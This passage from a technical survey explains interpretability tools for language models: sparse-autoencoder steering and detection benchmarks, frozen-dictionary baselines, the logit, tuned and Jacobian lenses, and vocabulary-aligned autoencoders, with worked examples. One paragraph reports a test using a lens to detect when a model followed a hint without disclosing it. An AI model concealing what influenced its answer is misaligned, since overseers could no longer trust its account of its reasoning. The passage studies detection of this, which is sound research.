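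When Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B with these features, the scores for several forums were about level with AxBench's LoRA score but below prompting. They had tuned the method on seven forums and layer 32, so the results from layer 17 and the other four forums are a fairer test. The way they chose the steering strength probably doesn't explain the improvement. They chose a strength for each feature and believed that AxBench had used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept.

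A slightly inaccurate label can reduce a response's AxBench score to 0, because a response about a neighbouring topic can get 0 for the concept and therefore 0 overall. Amplifying a "cavalry" feature made the model bring a horse into a sentence about a chicken, and amplifying a "Spain" feature made it write a code comment in Spanish. Both effects were obvious, but both responses got 0 for the concept because they didn't match the labels closely enough.

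On the concept rating alone, the new labels closed most of the gap between steering and prompting. This is the best evidence that labels were a weak point in AxBench, since the concept rating is the only one of the three that depends on the label. But the labels can't explain the whole improvement. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected also steered better than randomly chosen ones when both kept their old labels, so their method found better features as well as better labels. Simple tags such as "baseball" are also easier to work into a response, and prompting improved too.

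Jørgensen and Hansen were most surprised that removing the output score from their method made little difference. Choosing features by how well they matched the tags was mostly enough to find ones that steered. Choosing the best detector didn't help in AxBench, but there Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep just the 50 best matches. Their experiment therefore shows what a dictionary's best-labelled features can do, whereas AxBench shows what to expect from a typical one. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to get good steering from SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

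Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and don't recommend it in real products, but they see it as a way for researchers to check labels. How the reconstruction error is handled matters for these checks. Jørgensen and Hansen add the error back after changing a feature, so the rest of the activation stays as it was. Arad and colleagues describe passing on only the altered reconstruction, so their steered model also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture.

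### Detecting concepts

A feature that steers poorly might still be the best way to detect a concept. AxBench tested this on passages with and without a concept, including some that used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Difference in means scored 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940. SAE features scored 0.695 when chosen by their labels and 0.917 when chosen using the labelled examples. Both selections used the same dictionary, so most of the shortfall came from the labels or from how the researchers matched features to concepts. But a classifier that used only word counts, without the model's activations, scored 0.914. A language model wrote the passages, and they were evidently easy to recognise by their vocabulary, so a score of 0.917 isn't strong evidence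 about Gemma's internals.

Linear probes show how far detection and steering can come apart. They were among the best detectors and among the worst methods for steering.

Other comparisons from the same period were also discouraging. Arora and colleagues cite AxBench and a 2025 study of sparse probing (training a classifier on just a few features) by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues as evidence that methods trained on labelled data often outperform sparse dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues cite the sparse probing study as evidence of poor generalisation across tasks, and list 2025 work by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind among the negative results on practical applications.

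These losses to probes don't show that the model doesn't use SAE features. A researcher trains a probe on her own idea of a concept, so the probe has an advantage in any test of that idea. If the model divides "sports" into twenty narrower features, a probe for sports will outperform each one, even though the model uses the narrower features. The results do remove one reason for preferring SAEs, since someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can detect it with less work without an SAE. An SAE is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

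### Dictionaries that learned very little

Heap and colleagues had put random weights in the language model. Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows stay at their random starting values, so training changes only the threshold at which each feature becomes active and what it adds to the reconstruction.
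- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If the standard tests recognise features that an SAE has learned from the model, an ordinary SAE should beat all three by a wide margin. These are typical results, mostly for Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
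|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Labels predicted the activity of the soft-frozen features with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

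Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The probing result supports this conclusion well. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance, so finding a feature that detects a concept doesn't show that training produced it.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it looks, because a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still learn a lot about a concept. Let r be the starting direction and c the concept's direction, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The direction 0.8r + 0.6c also has length 1 and meets the limit, and its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.6 is far above chance.

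The editing test also separates the versions better than the raw scores suggest. It measures whether swapping feature values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of two parts, success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, so its overall score should be about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores about 0.23 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder about 0.1 above it. Training therefore helps, though edits using random directions can also partly succeed. The test also learns from examples which features to swap, and that selection can make up for a poor dictionary.

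### Which claim each result bears on

Most of the disagreement comes from treating readable, used and in control as one claim. Few of these experiments test more than one of them:

| Evidence | Claim | How it bears on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Used | Some of the computation runs through a remainder with no labels |
| Subject-verb circuits | Used | The model relies on certain features for this task, but neurons give an equally good circuit |
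| Repairing the profession classifier | Used, control | Ablating features that a person had read changed the classifier as she intended |
| AxBench steering | Control | A typical labelled feature controls the output poorly |
| Arad and colleagues; Jørgensen and Hansen | Control | Carefully chosen features do much better, though still worse than prompting |
| Wang and colleagues | Readable, control | A dictionary's readability is a weak guide to how well it steers |
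| AxBench detection and sparse probing | Readable | Simple methods with labelled examples detect known concepts better |
| Frozen dictionaries | Readable, control | High scores alone don't show that an SAE learned its features from the model |

Whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are the units the model computes with is a stricter question than any of the three claims. A model could use an SAE feature even if the feature is only one of several reasonable ways to divide up what the model represents. SAE features depend on the training seed, and one feature can absorb another, which both suggest that the divisions are partly arbitrary. To argue that the features are the model's own units, a researcher would need to show that they predict the results of new interventions better than neurons or a frozen dictionary do, and that they leave little in the error term.

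## Reading activations in the model's own vocabulary: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Each row of the unembedding matrix, W_U, is a direction already labelled with a token, but strictly the label applies only at the last layer. Researchers have built methods called lenses to read earlier layers in the same vocabulary. The main ones are the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens.

### The logit lens

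Let h_L be the final activation at one token position. The model predicts the next token by computing

softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns the token scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%.

In the residual stream, h_L is the activation at an earlier layer ℓ plus everything the later layers add:

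h_L = h_ℓ + later updates

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, drops the later updates and applies the same last step to h_ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

This gives the tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training because the model already contains W_U.

*J-Space* applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue correctly, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and recall that spiders have eight legs. In the lower layers examined, the top tokens were continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The lens showed the intermediate step, "spider", before the answer, but only in the last quarter of the model.

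### Why it fails in early layers

Later layers also transform what is already in the residual stream, so a concept's direction in an early layer can differ from its direction at the output.

A model with two tokens and two dimensions shows the problem. Suppose the row of W_U for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "dog" is (0, 1), leaving out the rescaling step. The activation at some layer is h = (0, 2), and the later layers swap its two coordinates by adding (2, −2). The final activation is then (2, 0), which gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 0, so the model predicts "cat". The logit lens applies W_U to (0, 2) instead and gives "dog" a probability of 88%, the same probability that a correct readout would give "cat".

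*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises evidence that this happens in real models. The more layers separate two activations, the more their statistics differ. The logit lens is also biased toward certain tokens whatever the input, and it fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The lens works better in late layers because few updates remain, so h_ℓ is already close to h_L.

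### The tuned lens

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction called the tuned lens. For each layer, they train a matrix A_ℓ and a bias b_ℓ to translate the activation before the model's last step:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the two-token model, the learned matrix would swap the coordinates, so the tuned lens would correctly give "cat".

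But the tuned lens's training rewards any shortcut from the activation to the final answer, including one that skips the steps in between. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaches the answer "red" by way of Mars. With their Jacobian lens, the top tokens are "color", then "Mars", then "red". With the tuned lens, the top token is "red" from layer 38 onwards (they number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth), and "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. A researcher therefore learns little from the tuned lens about how Claude arrived at "red".

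A small invented example shows how the training produces this shortcut. Let a be the amount of "Mars" in an activation, with a = 2 in one context out of a hundred and a = 0 in the rest. The later layers give the tokens these scores:

- "Mars" gets a.
- "Red" gets 3 × ReLU(a − 1).

When a is 2, "Mars" scores 2 and "red" scores 3, so the model outputs "red". The tuned lens can match both scores exactly by multiplying a by 1 for "Mars" and by 1.5 for "red". It then outputs "red" for an activation that contains only Mars, before the model has computed the colour.

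Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude's layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, so it barely changes the activation. The tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens there only because it adds a bias, which is the same for every input.

### Building the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on cause instead of correlation. It measures how the final activation would change in response to a tiny change in the earlier one. Because the change is tiny, its effect is proportional to it, and a table of slopes called the Jacobian describes that effect completely. The entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final activation per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier one.

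In the cat-and-dog model, the Jacobian J has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so raising the second coordinate of h by 0.01 raises the first coordinate of the final activation by 0.01 and doesn't change the second.

For a real model, Gurnee and colleagues build one matrix per layer:

1. Run the model on a text and record its activations.
2. Take the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate the Jacobian of the final activation at position t and at every later position t′. Later positions matter because attention carries information forwards.
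3. Average these Jacobians over all the pairs of positions in the text, and then over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from data similar to what models train on.

In symbols, the result is

J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last step:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

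In the cat-and-dog model, J h = (2, 0), so the J-lens gives "cat", as the model does. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, says that including later positions matters a great deal. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already looks up "basketball" when it processes "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A method that considers only the next token would tend to miss this, but the slope from "Jordan" to the later word "of" picks it up. The review notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

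The released code, *jacobian-lens*, instead adds up the slopes over the later positions and then averages over the starting positions. A 128-token text has 8,256 pairs of positions, so this makes the matrix's entries 64.5 times larger than a plain average over pairs would. The rescaling step removes that factor, so the ranking of tokens stays the same.

The rescaling step also introduces an approximation. The J-lens averages the effects on the final activation. Because the rescaling depends on the context, this is not the same as averaging the effects on token scores, as *REVEAL* (2026) notes.

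### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from a single text mixes what a concept generally makes the model output with how the model is using the concept in that text. The Mars example shows the difference.

In the one context where a = 2, a small increase in a raises the score for "red" three times as much as the score for "Mars". A lens built from that context alone would multiply a by 3 for "red" and by 1 for "Mars", giving scores of 6 and 2. It would favor the answer, "red", even more strongly than the tuned lens does.

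In the other 99 contexts, a is 0. A slight increase in a still raises the score for "Mars" but doesn't change the score for "red", because a − 1 stays negative. Averaged over all 100 contexts, the slope is 1 for "Mars" and 0.03 for "red". For the activation with a = 2, the averaged lens therefore gives "Mars" a score of 2 and "red" a score of 0.06, so "Mars" ranks first.

This works only because, in most contexts, the later layers don't turn "Mars" into "red". If they did so nearly everywhere, the averaged slope for "red" would be large and the J-lens would also skip ahead to "red".

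The advantage of averaging slopes over fitting a straight line also depends on how the data are distributed. If a followed a normal distribution, the average slope would equal the slope of the best-fitting line, by Stein's lemma, and averaging would have no advantage. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this kind to relate the J-lens to the best possible linear readout, with corrections for data that are not normal. A concept that is absent from nearly every context has a distribution far from normal, which may help explain why the two lenses behave so differently.

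The review gives a less formal explanation. Fitting a line captures everything that tends to follow when an activation represents basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. An infinitesimal change to the activation is too small to trigger that extra processing, so its effect stays closer to what the activation contains now.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) calculates a modified Jacobian for one input sequence instead of averaging over many. It does this by holding the model's nonlinear parts at the values they take on that input. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output with an error of about one part in a million, but each new sequence requires new matrices. The method is therefore useful for explaining one prediction, but it doesn't provide a fixed set of named directions to look for in other texts.

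### One direction per token

Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives a matrix with one row per token. Each row is a direction at layer ℓ, called a J-lens vector. Apart from the rescaling step, a token's score in the readout is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation.

In the cat-and-dog model, W_U is the identity matrix, so W_U J has the same rows as J. The J-lens vector for "cat" is (0, 1) and the one for "dog" is (1, 0). The logit lens assigned these two labels the wrong way round.

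A researcher interested in a single concept can take the dot product of an activation with that concept's J-lens vector, without ranking the whole vocabulary. She can also add the vector to the activation or swap it with another, as in the Spanish and French experiment.

The label on a J-lens vector means that more of this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the labelled token now or later. It doesn't directly describe the texts in which the direction is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-based labels for sparse autoencoder features likewise describe effects on the model's output. Their VocabProj method could use the J-lens instead of the logit lens to account for the later layers.

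### The J-space

A ranked list is often repetitive, since an activation that points towards "spider" will usually point towards "spiders" too. For a shorter inventory, Gurnee and colleagues look for a few J-lens vectors that together approximate the activation:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

Each v is a J-lens vector, and each strength c must be zero or positive. An algorithm called gradient pursuit finds the vectors and their strengths. Once the sum includes "spider", adding "spiders" improves it very little, so the algorithm tends to leave "spiders" out.

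The J-space at a layer is the set of all activations that such a sum can match exactly. Gurnee and colleagues usually set the limit k to 25 or less. For any other activation, the nearest point in this set is its J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component.

The word "space" is a little misleading because, unlike in an ordinary vector space, the sum of two activations in the J-space can fall outside it. If each activation needs 25 vectors and they share none, their sum could need 50, which is over the limit.

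The limit is essential because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. If its J-lens vectors span the whole space, then without the restrictions on k and on negative strengths, every activation could be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways, because the strengths could vary in 124,160 independent directions without changing the total.

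Even with the restrictions, the answer may not be unique. Suppose three J-lens vectors share a plane: "cat" = (1, 0), "dog" = (0, 1) and "pets" = (1, 1). Sparsity settles the case of the activation (1, 1), which needs only "pets". But the activation (2, 1) has two equally short descriptions:

- 2 × "cat" + 1 × "dog"
- 1 × "cat" + 1 × "pets"

Both are exact and use two vectors with positive strengths. Whether the inventory includes a word about dogs therefore depends on the algorithm, so researchers should be careful about drawing conclusions from a single word in it.

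Gurnee and colleagues based the limit of 25 on a measurement in which they added J-lens vectors until another one improved the approximation by less than random directions did. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this typically happened at around 25 vectors. These vectors don't necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. For example, after Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

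These vectors never explained more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explain, whereas a sparse autoencoder commonly explains over 80%. Gurnee and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features have decoder directions that align with the J-space. The others mostly track syntax and similar bookkeeping. A J-space inventory therefore leaves out most of an activation, and its value depends on whether the model makes special use of the small part it covers.

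### What a lens costs

For a model with activations of length 4,096, such as Llama-3.1-8B, each J_ℓ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of about 16.8 million numbers, which take up 34 megabytes at two bytes each. *jspace-lenses*, a set of files on Hugging Face, provides one such matrix for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Together, the matrices contain about 537 million numbers, or 1.1 gigabytes at the same precision. A sparse autoencoder with 262,000 features for just one of those layers would have about 2.1 billion numbers in its encoder and decoder.

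Calculating the matrices is the expensive part. A backward pass works out how one number at the end of the model depends on all the activations before it. The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published uses one backward pass per text for each coordinate of the final activation. Each pass fills in one row of the matrix for every layer at once. At length 4,096, the number of passes depends on how many texts go into the average:

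| Texts | Backward passes | Who used or recommends this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 million | Gurnee and colleagues' default |
| 100 | 410,000 | *jacobian-lens* calls this usable |
| 25 | 102,000 | The review's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model of a different size |
| 10 | 41,000 | Already beat the other two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The default takes a fair amount of computing. With 128 tokens per text, 4.1 million backward passes process about 524 million token positions. A backward pass through fixed weights takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the total is similar to running Llama on half a billion tokens. Collecting training data for a sparse autoencoder takes a similar amount of computing, but the lens then covers every layer and there is no dictionary left to train. Using 100 texts cuts the work by 90%.

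Averaging over a few texts takes minutes or hours. The review's team spent about an hour on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, using four texts and eight H200 graphics cards. *JLence*, an independent reproduction that also used small averages, took about 90 seconds on an Apple laptop for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 13 minutes for one with 7 billion. *jspace-lenses* saves computation by using 32 random combinations of the final coordinates instead of all 4,096 coordinates separately. If it does this for each of its 1,000 texts, it needs only 32,000 passes, but the result is noisier.

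Many users can skip this step because *jacobian lens*, another collection on Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses for specific models. But each lens is made for one version of a model, so a newly trained version needs a new lens.

Once the matrix has been computed, reading an activation with the Jacobian lens takes one more matrix multiplication than with the logit lens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this adds about 3% to the work of multiplying by W_U, which both lenses require.

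The roughly 4.1 million J-lens vectors across Llama's 32 layers need no labelling step. At Paulo and colleagues' rates with Llama as the scorer, writing labels for that many sparse autoencoder features would cost about $820, and testing the labels by detection would cost about $24,000. This comparison slightly favours the lens, because its free labels may still need checking or interpreting.

A lens can be built incorrectly and still give plausible readouts. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four such attempts, whose mistakes were found only by comparing the results with a published lens. One possible source of error is that "layer ℓ" can mean either the activation that enters the layer or the one that leaves it.

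Two checks are common. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix should reproduce the logit lens exactly, and nudging an activation should change the final activation by the amount the Jacobian predicts. In *JLence*, the prediction was within about 2% of the real change. Both checks may miss a misnumbered layer, so comparing with a published lens is still worthwhile.

### Recovering known intermediate steps

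Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew what intermediate concept the model should work out. The sets cover multi-step facts, word associations, several languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. The intermediate concept is always a single token that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted next token.

The evaluation covers every layer at one chosen position in each prompt. A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens in at least one layer. If a lens ranks the right concept first for 40 prompts out of 100 and in the top ten for 70, it recovers 40% at k = 1 and 70% at k = 10. The overall score combines the results for many values of k, and a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

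The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, so its training does little to make it show anything else.

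The ranking changes when the task is to predict the model's own next token. The tuned lens does best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens does worst, and is further from the final prediction than the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to see the steps before the answer. The tuned lens is better suited to finding how early the answer becomes predictable.

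The inventors of the J-lens produced these results and wrote the prompts. But the scoring may also hide some of the J-lens's advantage. The review notes that an intermediate concept probably remains in the activations until late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the logit lens gets full credit even if it finds the concept only there. Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe the logit lens as quite useful in practice and say it shows much of the same content as the J-lens, a little less reliably.

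Outside tests also found that the J-lens shows concepts at earlier layers than the logit lens does. *J-Space* reports that on the spider prompt for Gemma-3-4b, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens showed anything relevant. *JLence* tested Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers, on a prompt asking for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. The J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. Each test used a single prompt whose answer the researchers already knew, so the results show that the lens can work but don't measure how often it does.

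One commenter on the review tried a harder test, using a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. This advantage was smaller than the minimum the commenter had set in advance for a convincing result.

### Where the readouts are noise

How much a lens shows depends strongly on the layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found roughly four ranges:

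| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Noise | Guesses that hardly depend on the input |
| 38–58% | Begins to show intermediate concepts | Mostly noise | Mostly the eventual output |
| 62–92% | Intermediate concepts | Increasingly the same concepts | Mostly the eventual output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

In the first third of the layers, no small group of tokens stands out in the J-lens's scores, and the top token almost never matches the model's prediction. This may be because the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or because they contain such content in a form that the J-lens can't read. The second explanation is plausible because one matrix has to approximate most of the model, and a linear approximation across so many layers may be poor.

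An experiment that doesn't depend on the J-lens suggests that Claude settles on an interpretation at roughly the depth where the lens starts to work. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings, varying the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This doesn't rule out that earlier layers contain something readable.

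The boundary also varies between models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, *JLence* found "France" at the top of the readout by layer 6 of 28, while "spiders" didn't appear in Gemma-3-4b until layer 21 of 34. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, always reads at two-thirds of the model's depth instead of choosing a layer for each task.

The lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the results did not reproduce on that model. The code passed both common checks, and the predicted effect of a nudge was correct to within a millionth, so a programming error in the slopes is unlikely to explain the failure. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size.

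## Training a sparse autoencoder whose features sit near token embeddings

J-lens vectors come with names but account for little of an activation. Zhang and colleagues designed a hybrid method, VASAE (Vocabulary-Aligned Sparse Autoencoder), to give names to SAE features, which account for most of an activation but normally have no names. Each VASAE feature takes the name of the token embedding nearest to its decoder direction.

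### The alignment score and the anchor loss

A token's embedding is as long as an activation, so a researcher can compare it directly with a decoder direction. Let dᵢ be the decoder direction of feature i and w_v the embedding of token v. The feature's alignment score is its highest cosine similarity with any token embedding:

sᵢ = max over all tokens v of cos(dᵢ, w_v)

The anchor loss is minus the average score of the m features, and VASAE adds it to the reconstruction error of a top-k SAE:

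L = L_recon − λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)/m

A larger λ pulls the features harder towards the embeddings, which themselves stay fixed.

Suppose a feature has the direction (0.48, 0.6, 0.64), which has length 1, and the vocabulary contains three tokens:

- "street" = (1, 0, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.48
- "road" = (0, 1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.6
- "corner" = (0, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.64.

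The feature's score is 0.64 and its name is "corner". Turning the direction to (0, 0, 1) would raise the score to 1. If this were the only feature and λ were 0.1, the turn would lower the anchor term by 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, so it would reduce the total loss if it raised the reconstruction error by less than 0.036.

Training recalculates the nearest token as the direction moves. If the direction had been (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), the anchor loss would have pulled it towards "road". A feature can therefore finish with a perfect score for "corner" because it was slightly closer to that token early on, and the final score doesn't show how small that difference was.

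VASAE doesn't save much money on writing labels. At Paulo and colleagues' rate, labels for a dictionary of 128,256 features, the size that Zhang and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B, cost about $26. But VASAE must compare every feature with every token during training. For Llama, each calculation of the anchor loss requires 16.4 billion cosine similarities, so Zhang and colleagues calculated it only once every 50 steps. The method would save much money only if its names needed less checking than ordinary labels.

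### Reconstruction, with and without freedom to move

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each layer on Wikipedia text. Each dictionary had as many features as the model has tokens, with at most 32 active at a time. They compared VASAE with a standard SAE and with a fixed decoder, whose directions are exactly the token embeddings, so that only the encoder learns. These are averages across layers:

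| | GPT-2-small: variance explained | GPT-2-small: loss recovered | Llama-3.1-8B: variance explained | Llama-3.1-8B: loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.931 | 0.906 |
| VASAE | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.931 | 0.906 |
| Fixed decoder | −0.434 | −0.606 | −0.021 | 0.032 |

"Loss recovered" is the substitution measure from earlier, except that the baseline is an activation of all zeros instead of the average activation.

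VASAE matches the standard SAE on both measures. Both SAEs do worse in the last layer, where they explain about 82% of the variance in GPT-2 and 61% in Llama.

The fixed decoder fails badly, which is why Zhang and colleagues let the directions move. But their formula for the fixed decoder has no bias. With a learned bias, it could score about 0 on variance explained by always outputting the average activation. The negative scores therefore partly reflect the missing bias, and a fixed decoder with a bias would be a fairer test of whether the embeddings are enough.

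### How close the features get

Zhang and colleagues call a feature strongly aligned if its score is at least 0.8, a cutoff they chose after seeing how the scores were distributed. In GPT-2-small, 89–94% of VASAE's features meet this cutoff in layers 0 to 10, many with scores near 1, and 68.5% meet it in layer 11.

None of the standard SAE's features pass. Their scores cluster around 0.1–0.2, which is about what chance would give, since the highest cosine similarity between a random direction in 768 dimensions and 50,257 other random directions is typically about 0.15. A standard feature is therefore hardly closer to its nearest token than a random direction would be.

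The default λ of 0.0001 produced low alignment in Llama, so Zhang and colleagues raised it to 0.005 and examined three layers. In the first layer, 92.8% of features were strongly aligned. Alignment was lower in the middle layer and unstable in the last. The table's reconstruction figures are for the default λ, so the 0.931 and the 92.8% come from different dictionaries. In a separate check, the larger λ hardly affected reconstruction, but for Llama the check covered only the middle and last layers.

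Many features also share a name. The 119,016 aligned features in Llama's first layer have only 77,371 different names, and in GPT-2 the names cover a little over half the vocabulary. If two directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the same embedding, their similarity with each other is at least 2 × 0.99² − 1 = 0.96, so features with the same name and near-perfect scores are almost duplicates. At the cutoff of 0.8, the minimum is only 0.28, so two features called "corner" could point in quite different directions.

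### From a nearby token to a meaning

The loss rewards features for being near token embeddings, so high alignment shows that the training achieved this. It isn't independent evidence that the names fit the features. Finding a feature near a token's embedding in a standard SAE would be stronger evidence, because nothing in the training pulled it there.

The alignment rates also count every feature in the dictionary, including those that are never active. These features add nothing to any reconstruction, so only the anchor loss moves their decoder directions, and even a weak anchor loss can move them a long way over thousands of training steps. If such a feature started in a random direction, it would drift towards the nearest token embedding and could end up with a high score and a meaningless name.

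It is hard to tell how much this matters, because Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate rate for active features. But the fixed decoder's failure is a reason for suspicion. Token embeddings alone reconstructed the activations poorly, yet a dictionary with about nine tenths of its features near token embeddings reconstructed them as well as a standard SAE. The unaligned features may account for most of that reconstruction. Each dictionary for GPT-2's first eleven layers has roughly 3,000 to 5,500 of them, enough for a useful SAE. A simple check would be to delete all the aligned features and measure the reconstruction again.

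The case studies show that at least some aligned features are active. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-2 a sentence about a café on Baker Street, around the corner from an avenue. At each token, they displayed the aligned feature whose activity most exceeded its average over the sentence. These features had names including "located", "Street", "around" and "corners".

These names are plausible, but most repeat words from the sentence. Since the residual stream starts with the token's own embedding, listing the embeddings closest to the activation might have produced similar words. In Llama, the displayed names fitted the sentence in the first layer, were less consistent in the middle layer and were mostly unstable in the last.

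Even an active feature with a perfect score can have a misleading name. The anchor loss applies only to the decoder direction, but the encoder determines when the feature is active, so a feature named "corner" could be active on text that has nothing to do with corners.

The name can also misdescribe the feature's effect on the output. In the earlier two-token model, the later layers swapped the coordinates of the activation. If that model used the same vectors for its embeddings and its unembedding matrix, as GPT-2 does, a feature along the embedding for "dog" would have an alignment score of 1, but amplifying it would make the model predict "cat". Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a feature's name need not match its effect even in the last layer.

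Zhang and colleagues describe a feature's name as a starting point for inspection. They say that their evidence supports geometric alignment but not a causal interpretation.

### An experiment that would test the names

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a possible causal test in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, a study of standard SAEs. They examined features that are active on one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" or "triangle". In GPT-2-small, the decoder directions of these features had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the embedding of the token that activated them most, compared with 0.39 for other features. Most of the single-token features were in the first layer, where activations are still close to embeddings.

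For the causal test, they chose features whose decoder directions were clearly closer to one token's embedding than to any other. They ablated each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's score. They also ablated other features of similar strength as controls. The token's score fell significantly more than in the controls in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE.

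However, the result depended on the dictionary. With the SAEs for two Llama-based models, the token's rank hardly changed after 96–98% of the ablations, which suggests that other features compensated for the ablated one. With the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, the effects were largest in late layers, whereas VASAE's alignment is best in early ones.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether closeness to a token's embedding explained the effect by itself. Across 2,950 ablations of control features in Gemma-2-2B, closeness didn't predict how much the token's score changed (the correlation was −0.024). Single-token features also had larger effects than the most closely aligned controls in eight of nine tests. The matching was imperfect because few other features were as close to a token's embedding as single-token features were. Still, the results are evidence against using closeness alone to infer what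 a feature does.

A similar experiment on VASAE could have four steps:

1. Run the model on new text and keep only the features that are active.
2. Test how well each name predicts when its feature is active, compared with the second-nearest token and with a name taken at random from another feature.
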